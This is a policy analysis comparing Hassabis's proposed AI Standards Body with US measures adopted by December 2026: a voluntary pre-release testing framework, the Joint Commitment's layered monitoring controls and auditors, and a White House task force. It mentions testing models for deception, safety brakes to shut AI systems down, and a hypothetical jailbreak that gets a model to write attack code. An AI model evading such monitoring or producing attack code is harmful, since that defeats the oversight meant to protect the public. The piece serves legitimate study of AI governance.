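Coverage of the summit also compared AI with nuclear power. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) names no speaker in its headline, and the line below it attributes a different point to Hassabis, that regulation and opportunity need to be in balance. The headline is therefore not evidence that he publicly repeated the comparison with the IAEA that he reportedly made in private. The lessons could also be about how power companies run their plants, which has little to do with international inspectors.

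Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for legislation more directly, telling the same summit that "no company or technology should be above the law" and that technology companies had to get over their aversion to regulation. He also wanted "safety brakes" that would let people slow down or shut off AI systems, especially those that control critical infrastructure. These would complement Hassabis's certificates, because a test before release cannot stop a system that goes wrong months later.

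## How much of the plan has the United States adopted?

By early December 2026 the United States had a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new AI models, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors. It had no Standards Body, no test that a model must pass before release and no official power to coordinate a slowdown. The early-access system did not result from Hassabis's proposal, since it came from the executive order that President Trump signed six weeks before Hassabis published his essay.

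### A regulator under the SEC

Within a week of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet done so. Bloomberg's anonymous sources warned that the plan could change. Wiles usually joins a policy debate only when it involves many agencies and could hurt the president politically, so her review suggests the White House took the idea seriously.

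The proposal resembled Hassabis's more closely than anything the White House has announced since. It is unclear how much of it came from Hassabis. He had reportedly discussed parts of his plan with Bessent early in the summer, but Bessent had been worried about AI and the banks since April and, as Treasury secretary, would already have known about FINRA.

The two plans also had somewhat different aims. Bloomberg's sources said the administration wanted to satisfy both Wall Street firms that feared cyberattacks and AI companies that found its interventions inconsistent, and that both industries would help set the safety standards. Hassabis lists no bankers among the watchdog's board members. Banks would be useful allies in pushing for strict cyber tests, because they would be among the first victims of a model good at hacking, but they would have less reason to insist on tests for deception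 or biological weapons.

Bloomberg could not determine what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies, so the SEC did not yet supervise what they told ordinary investors, and it would have needed new powers from Congress to regulate their models.

The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot on 17 July set off a fall in AI-related shares, and officials sped up their work on clearer rules for American companies. But David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of AI models. Hassabis was due in Washington the following week to lobby for his plan, and he would have met people who disagreed about whether Kimi K3 was a reason for clear rules or for fewer rules.

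### CAISI loses its director

By 21 July Chris Fall had resigned as director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, after about three months. He had been the administration's second choice for the job. Kahn reports that Fall gave no reason for resigning, but that the centre was thought to have lost influence in a fight between agencies over who should lead on AI. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over temporarily.

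This turnover helps Hassabis's case for a body outside the government, because a centre that keeps changing directors will struggle to update its tests every quarter. But if Congress had the Commerce Department supervise a private Standards Body, CAISI's staff would be the obvious people to check its work, and a supervisor weakened by turnover would leave the companies with more influence.

### The unpublished testing framework

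Under Trump's June order, agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme for early access to powerful models. In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the scheme was nearly ready. It was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models would count as frontier and whether companies could really refuse.

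On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had roughly met its own deadline, but outsiders could not see the framework.

Five weeks later, the White House still had not published the framework, and a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking it to do so, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The large AI companies had read the framework, but officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

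It makes sense to keep some of the test material secret, and Hassabis also wants tests that developers haven't seen. But developers can know which models need review, how long a review takes and what happens to the results without seeing the questions. Google can plan a launch around those rules if it has read them. A small open-weight developer that hasn't read them can ask the government whether a finished model is covered, but by then it may have announced a release date and signed up customers.

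Hassabis would give open-source developers representatives on the board, making them harder to leave out. He would have to publish at least the qualifying benchmarks and thresholds for developers to know whether their models were Frontier-class, though he does not explicitly promise to publish the body's tests.

The secrecy also makes it hard to compare the framework with Hassabis's plan. The June order concerns cyber abilities, so the framework probably does not cover deception or biological weapons, though officials could have added other tests while drafting it.

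### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of several technology companies and signed a two-page agreement with six of them. Reporters have called it both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. No Chinese company signed, nor did Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop AI models.

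Mascellino describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from breaking into computer systems by accident.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
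3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They left open the possibility of a law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

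Until then, a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, and Trump said only that it was "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories also named no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

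Trump told reporters he preferred self-policing because it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models", given their complexity, and because the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who used AI for harm. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the agreement he had just signed, since an outside auditor has to get into the models, or at least into the systems that control them. The second covers criminals who misuse AI, but not a company that releases a dangerous model.

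The Joint Commitment covers one gap in Hassabis's plan. His review begins only when a developer is preparing a release, while the companies' controls should apply throughout training, so they could detect a dangerous model that its developer never intends to sell. But Hassabis wants one organisation to give every Frontier Lab the same tests, whereas under the Joint Commitment one company's auditor might run 10,000 trials and another's might read a few policy documents, and both could report that the controls were working.

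It is also unclear how much the companies had to change. According to Rugaber and colleagues, they were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. For example, Anthropic had let METR investigate its testing incidents before it signed.

The agreement owes more to the events of the summer than to Hassabis's essay. Duball traces it to cybersecurity incidents involving AI models and to developers' calls for a slower pace, the most prominent of which was Amodei's. Voters were also worried, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was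 a start and that the companies would do more.

### Auditors without a supervisor

The four layers look more like the checks on a company's accounts than like FINRA. American listed companies must have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and a board committee of independent directors to oversee the audit. Large ones usually also have an internal audit team.

Those checks can fail when nobody supervises the auditors. The energy company Enron had an audit committee and used one of the world's largest accounting firms, Arthur Andersen, as its auditor, yet it collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million the year before, slightly more than half of it for work other than auditing, so Andersen risked losing a lot of money if it upset its client.

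Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act limits the other services an auditor can sell to a company whose accounts it checks. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body under the SEC that inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment have promised to hire auditors, but nobody is responsible for inspecting those auditors. A body that supervised them would be a smaller version of Hassabis's Standards Body. It could set common methods, repeat some of the auditors' tests and stop companies from choosing whichever auditor is easiest to please. It would need less computing power than a body that tested every Frontier-class model itself, but it would depend more on the auditors' work.

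Critics of the agreement have mostly asked for something stronger. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight, which is close to Hassabis's position. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

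Londono (2026) takes a more favourable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation. He calls the agreement a positive step in many ways and thinks it could lead to a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions about how to govern frontier AI unanswered. A common standard would make the audits much more useful, because readers could compare companies' results.

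### The task force and its 120 days

At the September meeting, Trump also talked of appointing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He did not say who they would be or what they could do if a company broke its promises.

By mid-October the White House had an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton ran the SEC, the federal agency that supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, but this doesn't show that he wants to copy the arrangement for AI.

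The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If the 120 days began that day, they end on 12 February 2027. At its first official meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models and accountability for them.

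These subjects cover much of what Hassabis wants to test. But the council will write a report, while the Standards Body would run experiments on particular models and eventually keep some of them off the market. The task force is made up of administration officials, so it is not the independent organisation he proposed, though it meets the companies and may recommend creating one.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

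On the day he signed the Joint Commitment, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said the arrangement had raised concerns about the centre's independence, since it is officially part of the Commerce Department.

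A White House office can give a small testing centre more influence, which CAISI seemed to need after the summer. But it can also pressure testers to approve a friendly company's model or find fault with a critic's. This worry is reasonable because the companies have political ties. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, according to The Straits Times. There is no evidence that the donation affected any test. However, if testers answer to political staff, OpenAI's rivals may doubt a favourable result for OpenAI even when it is correct.

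An informal arrangement is especially hard to check because there may be no written instruction for Congress or a court to examine. Hassabis's private body would have somewhat better protection, as long as its federal supervisor had to give orders in writing and explain them.

### The December deadlines

The Joint Commitment originally had no dates. On 3 December task force officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

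| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Give some of its own staff the job of watching over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Have basic in-house standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

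Semafor, the news site that first reported the deadlines, wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That is fair, because dates make the companies' promises easier to check. In January, reporters can ask each company to name its auditor. But the deadlines are still voluntary, and a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the companies have not said when the auditors must finish.

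METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 78 days to assess the company's research, and a serious audit might take as long. An auditor who started on 31 December 2026 would then finish on about 19 March 2027, and a leading company could easily release a new model before then.

The order of the deadlines is also a little strange. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so for the first few weeks an auditor may not know what to audit against. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards stricter. But each company can write its own internal standards, so it could choose an auditor first and then write standards it already knew it could pass.

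A company's contract with its auditor will be more informative than its choice of auditor. The contract should state whether the auditor can examine unreleased models, run its own tests and publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission. The right to publish matters because Anthropic was able to cut evidence from METR's assessment. The published deadlines do not settle any of these points.

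### The plan beside what exists

The table compares seven parts of Hassabis's plan with what the federal government and the companies had agreed on by 6 December 2026. "Partly adopted" means that something similar exists or is scheduled, whether or not Hassabis caused it.

| Part of the plan | Status | What the United States has | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent body | Absent | A task force of officials, and a Commerce Department centre whose staff report informally to the White House | Stan, December; PBS News |
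| Industry funding for a shared tester | Absent | Each company has promised to hire its own auditor | Mascellino |
| Access before release | Partly adopted | A voluntary framework under Trump's June order | CBS News |
| Public benchmarks and thresholds, which the plan implies but does not promise | Absent when last reported | A framework that was still secret on 9 September | Stan, September |
| Outside auditors | Partly adopted | A voluntary promise to hire them by 31 December | Stan, December |
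| Mandatory pass | Absent | A voluntary agreement that creates no new legal duties | Mascellino |
| Power to coordinate a slowdown | Absent | A president who promises never to "stifle the growth" of AI | Rugaber and colleagues |

Neither of the two partly adopted measures began with Hassabis. Five companies were letting the Commerce Department test models before he published his essay, and Trump's order formalized that practice. Google and Amodei had proposed outside audits before him. Hassabis gave auditors a smaller role, assisting the Standards Body.

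Hassabis may have had more influence on the SEC-supervised proposal, but the Joint Commitment gives the SEC no role. Duball concludes that the United States will keep letting the largest developers regulate themselves.

The government has departed most from Hassabis's plan on the slowdown. On the day of the agreement, Trump said that the United States was leading the race and that the race had no second place. He was also unenthusiastic about an arrangement reached with China the week before for handling AI incidents. The government restricted access to particular models in June but did not limit the development of new ones. Some companies have shown restraint voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House lunch, and Altman said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

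### What would happen to Alder 4 now

Suppose an invented company, Fenwick AI, finishes a model called Alder 4 in December 2026. Fenwick has not signed the Joint Commitment, so it has not promised anyone an audit. It can ask the government whether the June order covers Alder 4 and, if so, can offer officials early access.

If government testers then found a jailbreak that got the model to write working attack code, Fenwick could fix it, as in the original calendar, or release the model unchanged. Officials could try to persuade the company to wait, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, or impose export controls, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

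Signing the Joint Commitment would make little difference to the launch. Fenwick would have to hire an auditor by the end of the month, but the auditor would assess the company's controls and would have no power to pass or fail Alder 4. The companies' main complaint in the summer was that the government improvised its response to each new model. It could still do so in December, because there was no public rule on which test results should delay a release.

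### The year-end target

Hassabis wanted the Standards Body to be operating within months, ideally before the end of 2026. As of 6 December, with 25 days left, he would almost certainly miss the year-end target.

Congress could not realistically pass a law in time. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI, and Duball described Congress as deadlocked in late September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said then that technological progress had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

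A voluntary body could be set up without a law, but it would still need money, staff, computing power and tests. The White House could announce one by the end of the year, but the body is very unlikely to be testing models by then. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September might open sooner because the companies already employ many of the experts. Without federal oversight, however, it would lack one of the main safeguards in Hassabis's plan.

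Hassabis's next good opportunity to win support for a common testing body is probably February 2027, when the task force's 120 days end. By then the six companies should have auditors and minimum standards, and the task force will be able to see whether the audits are comparable. If six auditors have used six different methods, officials will have a practical reason, which may persuade them more than an essay would, to want a common body.
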